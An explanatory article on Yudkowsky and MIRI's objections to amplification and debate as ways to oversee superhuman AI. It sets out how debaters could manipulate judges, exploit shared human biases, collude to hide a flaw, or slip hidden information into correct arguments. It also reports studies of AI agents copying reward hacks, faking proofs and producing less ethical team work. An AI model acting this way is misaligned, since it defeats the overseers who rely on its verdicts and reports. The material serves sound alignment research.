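# Yudkowsky and MIRI's objections to amplification and debate

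## What amplification and debate propose, and the standard Yudkowsky holds them to

Iterated amplification and debate are two methods for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Such methods are known as scalable oversight. Researchers at OpenAI published these two in 2018. In amplification, a person answers questions with the help of many copies of an AI assistant, and a new assistant then learns to reproduce the group's answers. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner.

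Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he co-founded, think that neither amplification nor debate would work on a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. They doubt that the result would be aligned, meaning that it would try to do what its overseers want even in situations the overseers cannot check. Yudkowsky argues that a group of limited agents is not aligned merely because its members are, that AI debaters could manipulate a human judge or exploit errors that human judges share, and that a weaker overseer cannot check stronger reasoning.

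### The scoring problem

Training needs someone or something to score the output. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how well a person can demonstrate or judge them. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robot gripper. A person could not steer a simulated robot through a backflip but can recognise a good one, which is enough for training. Training is harder when a person cannot tell whether the finished answer is right, because the behaviour is too complicated or the flaw too subtle. For example, only a player of roughly the same strength can judge a move by a superhuman Go program.

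People could still score such work by how good it looks to them. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Geoffrey Irving described what tends to happen then, using an example from Go. If developers train a Go program only against an opponent of fixed strength, the program soon becomes a bad player, because it learns whatever beats that opponent and then loses horribly to a strong one. The overseer is the person, model or group whose judgment supplies the score, and a human overseer has a fixed strength too. Amplification and debate are both attempts to make the overseer's judgment improve along with the AI.

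### Amplification and distillation

Call the person H and the current assistant A[n]. Each round has two steps. In the amplification step, H takes a question that is too hard for H or A[n] alone, splits it into smaller questions, hands those to copies of A[n], and assembles the replies into an answer. In the distillation step, developers train a single faster model to give the group's answer directly. That model is the next assistant:

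A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

Then H starts over with copies of A[n+1]. The human never changes from round to round; only the helpers improve.

OpenAI's first experiments used toy problems with known solutions, such as finding the shortest path between two points on a graph, with an algorithm in place of the human. For example, suppose A[0] knows only the length of each single road on a map. To find the shortest route between two towns, H picks a possible halfway town, asks one copy of A[0] for the distance from the start to that town and another for the distance from there to the end, and adds the two. H repeats this for every possible halfway town and keeps the smallest total. Together, H and the copies can handle routes of up to two roads, and A[1] learns to give those answers directly. With A[1] as the helper, the same procedure handles up to four roads. After ten rounds it handles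 up to 1,024, though H still only adds two numbers at a time and compares the totals.

Road maps are an easy case because H can follow a fixed recipe. The explainer *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* stresses that amplification in general has no such recipe and is an interactive process directed by human decisions, more like a chief executive delegating to a large team. The scheme depends on people being able to split up *any* hard question this way, including ones that call for a new concept, and whether they can is an open question.

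The argument for safety is an induction. The first assistant is assumed to be aligned, since it is weak and learns from H directly. If A[n] is aligned, then H working with copies of A[n] should be more capable than H or A[n] alone, and also aligned, since every member of the group means well. If distillation copies that group faithfully enough, A[n+1] is aligned too, and so on up to systems far more capable than H. Every step has to hold, because a fault in one round's assistant carries over to the next round's teacher, which consists mostly of copies of that assistant.

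### One debate, and the complexity result

In debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit, and a human judge decides which agent said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, so each agent trains only to win. After training, users can take the opening answer without running the debate.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is winning. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge, who had forgotten about passports, now favours Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side believes that no further statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's confidence isn't enough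 to end it, because the judge also felt sure after each of the earlier statements.

The full case for Bali over Alaska is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees only one path through it. If both players are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play one game. This depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

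They also prove a theorem about an idealised version, in which a computer program H replaces the human judge. The program must be fast, meaning that its running time grows only as a polynomial in the length of the question. What such a judge can settle depends on how the AIs use it:

| What the judge does | Formula | Questions it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | H(q) | P: a fast program can solve them |
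| Checks one AI's answer x | ∃x H(q, x) | NP: a fast program can check a solution |
| Hears a statement x and a rebuttal y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, a class above NP |
| Hears a debate of polynomial length | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE: a program with modest memory can solve them, however long it takes |

The symbols can be read as a game. In the third row, Alice wins if there exists a statement x such that, for all rebuttals y, the judge sides with her. Complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP. PSPACE includes perfect play in any game of limited length, and simulations that run for an exponential number of steps.

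Counting primes shows how debate lets a judge settle a question too large to check directly. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below about a million, which is more than the judge can count. Alice must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false too. Bob points to that half, and Alice has to split it again. After about twenty rounds, they disagree only about whether one number is prime. The judge checks that number, having otherwise only added and subtracted. Because Bob can expose a false total this way, Alice's best strategy is to give the true count at the start.

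The theorem means that a weak judge can reach correct verdicts on questions far beyond its own powers, provided that both debaters play perfectly. It also assumes a great deal about the judge. For each problem, the mathematician chooses a program H that fits it, and H applies its rule without error every time. No statement can flatter it, tire it or mislead it about the last small step. Nobody can design a human judge to fit the problem, and a debater that plays perfectly to win will exploit a human weakness if doing so wins. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and say that debate with real people needs extensive testing before anyone trusts it. In their one experiment, which involved no people, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate over which pixels to reveal raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent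 with six pixels.

Debate's supporters have since added conditions of their own. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives a recipe for rewarding the right behaviour. The recipe requires good human input, a guarantee that training explores enough of the possible behaviour, and a solution to obfuscated arguments. These are false arguments whose flaw neither the judge nor the honest debater can efficiently locate.

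### The people and their exchanges

Paul Christiano devised iterated amplification and co-wrote the debate paper. He led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent training from human feedback, and later ran AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, according to the introduction to Patel's (2026) interview, *Paul Christiano*. Irving, the debate paper's lead author, went on to Google DeepMind and the UK's AI safety institute, and is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation working on aligning superintelligence.

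Neither Christiano nor Irving claims the problem is solved. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy mathematical setting, that scalable oversight keeps working once the models have superintelligent abilities.

Their main exchanges with Yudkowsky run over eight years:

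- 2018: Yudkowsky writes a long critique of amplification, and Christiano answers it point by point in the same document.
- 2021: MIRI hosts a series of written conversations between Yudkowsky and researchers who disagree with him, including Christiano and Rohin Shah.
- 2022: Yudkowsky publishes *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone.
- August 2026: Yudkowsky and Irving discuss scalable oversight for 90 minutes in front of an audience at the ILIAD III conference, in an exchange transcribed by gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*.

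Yudkowsky's 2018 critique is harsh about Christiano's scheme, but he wrote that he was still excited by Christiano's thinking and just didn't think it worked in its present state. He recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano said he could use, and wished the figure were larger. He warned that he might be attacking a straw version of the proposal. He also admitted that he could not point to any MIRI paper that works to align an advanced AI, and said that an idea that directly addresses even one of the difficulties is a large and unusual accomplishment. Christiano accepted most of the difficulties as real but could not see why Yudkowsky thought them about as hard as solving alignment from scratch. He expected most of them to affect MIRI's own line of research too.

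MIRI did not have one view on this. Evan Hubinger, then a researcher there, wrote in 2021 that Christiano's work was good but hard to replicate. He wanted more people to work directly on one of its central problems, getting a model to tell its overseers everything it knows. He thought that what Christiano was attempting was probably impossible, but valued the attempt for what it would teach. Hubinger later moved to Anthropic. Writing under his forum name, evhub (2025), he judged in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", but he remained very worried about future ones.

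### The first critical try and the pivotal act

Yudkowsky's objections are hard to understand without knowing the standard he sets, because a method can improve every model on the market and still not meet it. He states this standard most fully in *AGI Ruin*, which is on MIRI's website.

Yudkowsky begins with what he calls the first critical try. He argues that above some level of capability, an unaligned AI kills everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. Researchers can gather evidence from weaker systems, but the method has to work the first time they run a system above that level. He thinks most of the danger comes from this fact. With unlimited retries, he writes, people would learn within a hundred years which ideas work.

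Some of Yudkowsky's examples of a system past the critical point involve nanotechnology, or an AI that breaks out onto the internet. Another is an AI that has any two-way channel to humans and is clever enough to treat them as "manipulable machinery". A debater has such a channel by design, because it addresses a judge whose verdict shapes its training. So on Yudkowsky's account, a sufficiently capable debater could be past the critical point while still in training.

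Yudkowsky argues that building only weak, safe systems is not enough, because everyone else remains free to build strong ones. He guesses that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. He remarks that a sponge is safe, but building one does not stop a rival lab from building a dangerous AI six months later. For him, success therefore means aligning an AI that can perform a *pivotal act*, a single feat large enough to prevent anyone else from building a catastrophic system. His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He says he does not advocate this, and offers it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the AI would need to be.

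Yudkowsky also does not think there is a weak pivotal act, meaning one that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out and that would still stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. If such an act were that easy, people could already do it without AI. He gives the example of releasing a chatbot on social media to improve public debate, which he says would be "cool" but wouldn't stop anyone from building dangerous AI.

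That test is demanding, but less strict than readers often assume. Yudkowsky would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not require proof, or an AI that shares human values exactly. Nor does he say that alignment is impossible in principle. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turn out to work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He claims that nobody has that textbook and that the field is not on course to write it in time.

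One half of the standard, success on the first critical try, applies to any AI that could kill everyone, whoever builds it and for whatever purpose. The need for a pivotal act depends on a further prediction, that nothing else will stop the other developers. MIRI now puts its hopes in governments. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-authored, argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe. If governments did hold everyone back, amplification or debate could be used for something more modest, such as keeping a moderately superhuman research assistant honest. But Yudkowsky had argued in 2022 that restraint among the big developers only postpones the deadline, unless progress in both chips and algorithms halts across the whole world.

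## Whether alignment survives amplification

The safety argument for amplification assumes that a person and aligned assistants working together are aligned as a group. Yudkowsky's (2018) *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* disputes first that assumption and then the claim that distillation can safely copy such a group.

### What the group understands and its members don't

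Yudkowsky starts by saying that a system made of aligned parts isn't automatically aligned, which he expects others to accept. He illustrates this with John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a person in a room who speaks only English produces fluent Chinese answers by following rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. Yudkowsky holds that the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the person inside doesn't. But then the person has no influence over what the answers mean. If the room orders a meal, the person's taste in food doesn't affect the order.

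He thinks amplification would put its agents in the same position. When he pressed Christiano on what a very large amplified group would look like, Christiano described people who each live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, and said that none of them has any concept of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". On his account, an agent's good intentions can guide only what the agent understands. Even if everyone in the bureaucracy were kind, honest and free to depart from the rules, they couldn't steer it away from a harmful plan that none of them could recognise as harmful.

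Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name a task that such a group could not do. Yudkowsky chose inventing Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. The slope of the error shows which way to adjust them, and the curvature, or how fast the slope changes, helps to show how far. The full table of curvatures is called the Hessian, and for a network with a million parameters it has a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization uses the curvature without writing out the table. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody used the method any more, but he picked it because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus use it in a design.

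His imagined agents are clever but start out knowing only arithmetic. Each exists for one day, long enough to learn algebra. Yudkowsky could not see how any number of them would invent the method unless each carried out steps of some larger program without understanding them, like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. The understanding would then be in the program, and nothing would ensure that its goals matched the agents' goals.

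Christiano replied that he had never argued that aligned parts make an aligned whole. "Unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens", he wrote; specific optimization pressures produce it. He wants to build weak agents with no harmful optimization inside them, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. Yudkowsky expected that if the group tried out a huge number of plans and kept whichever one its members approved of most, the search would end up hacking the members, who "are not secure systems". Christiano conceded that aligned agents can run an unaligned search, and that amplification works only if the group can become more capable without one.

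In the comments, a reader accused him of claiming to have removed the pressure towards misalignment. He answered that removing it was the goal, and named several sources of pressure he was still struggling with. People in the group might optimize hard to stay competitive, in ways they can't align. Some ideas might spread through the group because they are good at spreading. And a human's behaviour might occasionally turn into harmful goal-seeking.

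Yudkowsky also worried about what would stop errors from accumulating. Christiano had offered AlphaGo as a model of amplification. The program searches through possible moves, a network learns to predict what the search finds, and the next search uses the improved network. Yudkowsky pointed out that the rules of Go determine who won. Without that outside score, a network trained to predict its own later outputs can only arrive at the outputs it would have reached anyway. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for an arbitrarily long time. But he thinks humans would eventually converge on good enough answers, even if they think in short stretches.

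Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that aligned members are not enough to make the amplified system aligned. They disagree about whether people can divide hard thinking into pieces that a single agent can understand, and still get the answer. Christiano proposed finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and running experiments on them.

### Imitating a human

Distillation has its own problem, because training rewards only what a test can measure. Suppose a developer wants a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, and tests it by running it and counting its moves. The program could pass even if it also switched the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends mobile-phone signals. Yudkowsky calls this the X-and-only-X problem. It is easy to check that an output does X, but hard to check that it was optimized only for X. A careless team can train on the test alone, but he thought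 that difficulties of this class could plausibly add two years to the development of a safe AI.

An exact imitation of a human would avoid the problem, because its outputs would have only the properties of the human's outputs. If Christiano wouldn't hide a transmitter in a puzzle solver, an exact imitation of Christiano wouldn't either. Yudkowsky found this the most interesting idea in the proposal.

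Imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. It is easier to build a program that beats the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar can't tell from his. A person is far smarter than a pocket calculator but still can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI able to imitate a person exactly would have to be a superintelligence. Developers would then need a dangerous, unaligned system before they could begin the procedure meant to produce an aligned one. That system would have to imitate whole amplified groups as well as single people.

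A less exact imitation can be made with a less dangerous AI, but how much of the safety guarantee remains depends on the kind of error. Yudkowsky thinks the guarantee mostly holds if the only flaw is that the imitation is Christiano with five fewer IQ points. It fails if the imitation only has to be good enough that a human can't tell the two apart, because that standard allows every harmful property a human can't detect.

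He gave another reason for doubt in 2022, in item 32 of *AGI Ruin* on MIRI's website. He argues that words expose only an outer layer of human thought, and that the layers beneath it cannot be put into a dataset. He concludes that training a powerful system purely on human words is hard and probably impossible, unless the system is strong enough to contain inner intelligences that work out how humans think. Such a system would no longer be working as an imitation of human thought.

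Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible, and said that his approach didn't depend on it. He had two other things in mind:

- *Informed oversight.* A smarter agent inspects a weaker one and detects when an action has a harmful side effect. To do this it needs insight into the weaker agent's thinking, for instance from a model that shares its internal parameters and produces explanations.
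- *Worst-case reliability.* Developers find the situations in which an agent is most likely to behave badly, or prove that it won't, or understand its internals well enough to see why it won't.

With both in place, an imperfect imitation could make many mistakes without working towards anything harmful. Christiano called both problems hard and wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if someone convinced him that either was impossible. The smarter inspector also has to come from amplification, so this reply to the imitation dilemma depends on a good answer to the composition argument.

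A related hope is that the assistants need only be corrigible, meaning they try to help and let people correct them, and that small errors wouldn't destroy this property. Christiano paid for criticism of his approach in a 2018 contest, *Prize for probable problems*. The largest award listed there, $5,000, went to Wei Dai for a post and discussion about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces.

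### Catching a dishonest predictor

The critique also examines a way to get faithful imitations from AIs that developers can't trust. As Yudkowsky understood an earlier version of the plan, developers would train a million predictors of human behaviour, diverse enough that at least one tries to predict faithfully. Where the predictors disagreed, developers would ask a real human and drop the predictors that did worse.

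A dishonest predictor could corrupt the result by faking only a tiny fraction of the messages. Suppose the bureaucracy sends a quadrillion messages, and faking any one of a billion of them could be enough. To produce fakes, the predictor must give them some probability, which it has to take from the genuine messages. Yudkowsky supposes that it shifts one millionth of the probability. Across the billion vulnerable messages, that would still produce about a thousand fakes.

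Now a real human answers. If the honest predictor gave that answer probability p, the dishonest one gave it p × (1 − 1/1,000,000). Each sample therefore favours the honest predictor by a factor of only about 1.000001, and after N samples the odds in its favour are roughly

e^(N/1,000,000) to 1

| Human samples | Odds in favour of the honest predictor |
|---|---|
| 1 million | about 2.7 to 1 |
| 7 million | about 1,000 to 1 |
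| 14 million | about 1 million to 1 |

Seven million samples aren't enough, because dishonest predictors can bet on chance events. If a million of them spread their bets over the possible results of ten coin flips, about a thousand will guess right by luck and gain a lead of a thousand to one. Cancelling that lead takes seven million more samples. Each sample is a human thinking for a day, so fourteen million samples would take about 38,000 years of human work. Yudkowsky suspected developers would need that many for *every* bad predictor, though he said he could be wrong.

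Christiano guessed that, under plausible assumptions, a roughly constant number of samples per bad predictor would be enough. He gave no derivation, but said that people are good at tricky maths problems and that this one didn't scare him much compared with the others. He had also grown pessimistic about using large collections of predictors, partly because a million might be too few. The calculation therefore counts against a method he had largely given up, and does not address informed oversight or worst-case reliability.

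Yudkowsky said he could accept a scheme that ran about twenty times slower than an unsafe competitor, while Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". Yudkowsky also wanted the scheme to work with about a hundred vetted people, and he wanted the group to be strong enough for a pivotal act while still being governed by its members' good intentions. He asked why, if developers could trust one powerful AI to do the imitating, they wouldn't use the same method to align a powerful AI directly.

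### Whether people can split up hard thinking

In 2018, Christiano was optimistic about his proposed experiment. He thought there was a good chance that moderately trained people could break a task like designing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces without acting as "human transistors". He expected good demonstrations within one or two years. For the hardest tasks, ordinary people would take a shortcut by filling in parts of the reasoning and expanding a part in full only when a sceptic challenged it.

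Two years later a reader asked whether the demonstrations had materialised. Christiano answered that progress was reasonable but "much slower" than he had hoped. The work then concerned physics problems, which he considered easier than the Hessian example. He invited the reader to check again in a year, and to count a lack of improvement on even these easy cases as further evidence. By his own account, the test he had set had not gone as he predicted. This was weak support for Yudkowsky, since slow progress on a research problem doesn't show that it can't be solved.

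In the comments, Christiano asked one sceptic whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, really couldn't match one scientist working for a year. The sceptic thought they probably could, because a newcomer could spend a day or two learning what the others had found and then add something. A trillion scientists with ten minutes each seemed different to the sceptic, because none of them could hold the existing knowledge in their head. The knowledge would exist only in how the group was organised, and nobody would be able to notice if it was dangerous.

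Christiano answered that a group can store a theory in parts, with different people keeping track of different conditions the theory must meet. He claimed that people can divide up anything they can state formally, including calculus, because intuition mainly saves the time that formal steps would take. He recognised that this brings back the question of how a group can tell whether a theory none of its members grasps is only making predictions or is pursuing a goal of its own. He thought the group could divide up that check too. If it can't, Yudkowsky's objection stands even for a group that succeeds at the task.

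### Groups of AI agents

Researchers now have direct evidence on a related question, whether AI agents that behave well alone also behave well together. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams running on the same model, using the same twelve tasks for both. Ten tasks involved writing consulting proposals, in scenarios based on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies. The other two involved building software: a news recommender that could gain views by promoting misinformation, and a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

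Teams of Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. The gap nearly closed on two of the three kinds of task with the next version, Opus 4.5. The table gives the change in ethics score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a team replaced a single agent.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | −0.483 | −0.045 |
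| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | −0.142 |

Single agents refused more of the consulting requests than teams did, but that explained only about a fifth of the gap between Opus 4.1 teams and single agents on those requests. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical. Two OpenAI models showed no general gap, though one scored low on ethics even when it worked alone.

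The transcripts look a good deal like Yudkowsky's bureaucracy. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, contributed to harmful proposals without considering ethics. Agents with a view of the whole raised concerns, but the others ignored them and then dropped them from later emails. An important difference is that any of these agents could have understood the full plan if shown it, while nobody in Yudkowsky's example could, however well informed they were.

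In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), better models did not reliably make better teams. The paper repeated the sepsis task with a team of one manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's system was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. On the news recommender, the same model had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at 3 points.

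On the sepsis task, teams did worse mostly because nobody took responsibility. They were less likely than the single agent to test the finished system, to notice that it harmed patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Those three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the single agent's advantage. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most effective change was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety document for everyone. Teams building ordinary software can benefit from this, but a safety lead works because one agent can understand the whole product, and amplification is meant for questions that no single member can fully understand.

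*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cautions that none of these comparisons establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Christiano's induction starts from an aligned assistant, so a defender could say that these teams merely brought out faults their members already had. But real assistants will also have faults, and a scheme that magnifies them at each round would still have a problem.

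Bad behaviour can also spread by imitation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them on a single OpenAI model. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 percent of agents who could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

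An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents cut the overall cheating rate on the first problem from 30 to 12 percent, and on a second problem no agents cheated. Cheating also varied sharply by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

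Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the results show copying. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require copying or rule-breaking. In his argument, every member does its job honestly, and the harm comes from a plan that none of them understands. The results are more relevant to one of the pressures Christiano listed, ideas that spread because they are good at spreading. Such ideas would have fewer chances to spread in basic amplification than through a shared record, because each copy of the assistant sees only the question it receives. A group that shared its working notes to save effort would lose that protection.

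The same thing has happened outside controlled experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make an unproven conjecture trivially true. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good technique found the fraudulent ones, and the swarm soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* examines another case, in which OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested. It is unclear how much those agents influenced one another, because they were unlikely to have found the message board involved unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

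## Whether human judges can decide debates between superhuman AIs

Debate works only if the human judge picks the right winner. Yudkowsky worries about manipulation and the errors that judges share, and also that the two debaters could work together against the judge. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. For example, a rule that stops an AI from flattering the judge wouldn't prevent the debaters from colluding.

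### Manipulating the judge

*AGI Ruin* argues in item 18 that an AI whose reward signal is a person's score can earn a high score either by giving the good answers its developers want or by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the person who does the scoring. In a debate, the score is the judge's verdict, so a debater that had learned to want favourable verdicts would have a reason to take control of the judge if it could.

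In the comments on *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), one of MIRI's written conversations, a reader objected to debate on grounds they thought were similar to Yudkowsky's. The reader argued that the reward for winning a debate doesn't make the AI see taking over the world as good or bad, so the AI would care about it only as a means to something else. The reader couldn't predict which aspect of winning the AI would come to value, but thought it more than 50 percent likely that the AI could get more of it by taking over. That number is a guess, and it depends on the AI planning beyond the current debate.

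Yudkowsky adds in item 20 that human errors are regular and predictable, so the model that best predicts people's answers will also predict their mistakes. If judges give too much credit to confident speakers, a debater trained on their verdicts will learn that confidence wins, whether or not the speaker is right. Training on more verdicts from the same judges would reinforce this.

In item 36, Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they don't know. He allows that a superintelligence might not beat a person at tic-tac-toe, which is simple and fully understood. But people understand their own minds poorly, and minds are subject to optical illusions, hypnosis and mania. He expects a superintelligence to exploit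 the human mind to defeat us, by means we wouldn't understand even if we saw them.

Debate has a defence that ordinary training lacks, because a debater gains by exposing its opponent's tricks. Some illusions persist even after they are explained. Two lines can still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal, but that person can measure them with a ruler and trust the result. An honest debater would have to give the judge a check they can trust in the same way for every trick its opponent might use. Nobody has shown that this is always possible, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't prove it impossible.

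A debater could also pursue an aim of its own without lying. In the holiday debate described earlier, several true points might win the argument for Bali, and Bob could choose the ones that also steer the traveller towards a particular airline. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) model this possibility mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. One AI, Alice, reports the probability of each next step in a long computation. Her opponent, Bob, can stop her at any step and ask the verifier to check the reported probability by sampling.

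Sampling is never exact, so the verifier has to tolerate small discrepancies. In one version of debate, the tolerance is 1/(4d), where d is about 150 times a measure of how sensitive the computation is to small errors. If that measure is 1, a debater, Alice, can shift each reported probability by almost 1/600. If the true probability is 0.5, she could report 0.501 if the answer to some hidden question is yes and 0.499 if it is no. Each report reveals little, but the total information she can convey grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and she can still win with a correct answer.

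Holland and colleagues propose having Bob look for a persistent bias across many rounds. This narrows Alice's options but makes more work for the verifier, and it doesn't guarantee that she conveys no hidden information. Their result is a version of Yudkowsky's X-and-only-X problem, because a judge can confirm that an argument is correct without learning what other purposes its author had in choosing it. It shows that a method can guarantee correct verdicts without ensuring that the debate is safe to read. However, the model contains no people or trained AIs, and it measures hidden information, not successful persuasion.

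### Collusion between the debaters

The debate game is zero-sum, so neither AI can raise its score by helping the other. Yudkowsky objects that the AIs may want things other than the score. Item 34 of *AGI Ruin* describes twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing a world with humanity. He expects the superintelligences to cooperate with one another and leave humans out, partly because humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so can't join agreements that depend on such reasoning.

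Item 35 applies this to schemes in which one AI checks another. Suppose developers ask one AI to design a nanotechnology system, and it secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. They ask a second AI to check the design, and that one secretly wants paperclips. Even without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify that commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it does better by approving the design than by reporting it, and the humans see a design that has passed inspection.

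Yudkowsky gives a second version that doesn't need such commitments. The designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside the design, and a sufficiently capable checker can see that this new AI will divide the universe between the designer and the checker. In the equivalent debate, Bob would notice the fatal flaw in Alice's plan but raise a weaker complaint.

The deal requires that each AI have goals beyond the debate and that the checker can trust the designer. A checker that cared only about its score in the current round would report the flaw. Yudkowsky himself says that human-level AIs could not make the version of the deal that uses logical commitments. In the swarm experiments described earlier, agents copied one another's cheats. Those experiments show that misconduct can spread without bargaining, but they aren't evidence that AIs can make deals like this.

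In a forum comment, Irving explained that a debater shouldn't be able to hide things from its opponent if the two are similar and the opponent can look at the debater's thoughts or the information it is working from. That protection fails if the debater is a much stronger or very different model, so debate works best as a check when developers choose near copies as debaters. But near copies would presumably also find it easiest to predict each other and to act on any goal they shared.

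### Errors that judges share

Yudkowsky's 2026 essay *Cat-Belling Problems* argues that debate would fail even if the debaters never colluded and used no strange tricks, because human judges make mistakes in the same direction. The title comes from the fable in which mice agree to hang a bell on the cat, then realise that none of them can do it. A cat-belling problem is a step so hard that the rest of a plan is useless until someone solves it.

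The essay's main example is an inventor who claimed in the 1990s to have designed a spaceship drive that produced thrust without pushing anything backwards. When people pointed out the flaw, he said that his "compensators" fixed it and that he had a spreadsheet to prove it. Yudkowsky could reject the design without seeing the spreadsheet, because every interaction in known physics conserves momentum, so any machine made of ordinary parts must conserve it too. Adding parts only makes the mistake harder to find. He thinks debate is a similar machine built from human judgments, and he wants to know which part turns unreliable judgments into reliable ones.

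He put this to Irving in their discussion at ILIAD III. According to gustaf's transcript, the two began by taking turns stating beliefs they suspected the other would reject, and the listener held a hand higher the more he disagreed. Yudkowsky first said that aligning a superintelligence is beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

A long part of the discussion was about debate. By Yudkowsky's account, he asked how a system could produce reliable arguments if the human judges let through some bad steps "in a statistically correlated way". It seemed to him that methods for building something reliable from unreliable parts rely on the parts failing at random, and he thought people don't fail that way. He then said that debate obviously wouldn't work if every judge flipped a coin, and asked what property judges need that coin flips lack,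 other than being statistically unbiased.

Irving said it was a good question and that he might have to get back to Yudkowsky. Several people at the conference later told Yudkowsky that this moment had changed their minds. One listener remembered Yudkowsky then asking whether various GPT models had the necessary property, and thought Irving had no clear answer to that either.

A calculation shows why the question matters. Take 101 judges who decide independently, and go with the majority.

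| Type of question | Each judge is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% of the time | about 98% of the time |
| Judges share a bias | 40% of the time | about 2% of the time |
| A random mix, with one question in ten biased | 58% on average | about 88% of the time |

Judges' random mistakes cancel out on ordinary questions, but when judges are biased toward the wrong answer, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. With a thousand judges, the majority would almost never be right. Yudkowsky compares this to an old joke about measuring the Emperor of China's nose by asking people who have never seen him. Averaging more guesses makes the estimate more precise but brings it no closer to the nose's actual length.

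The mixed row looks tolerable only if questions are drawn at random, and in a debate they aren't. A debater who knows where the jury's bias lies will argue for claims that depend on it, and can push the jury's accuracy from 88 percent down towards 2 percent.

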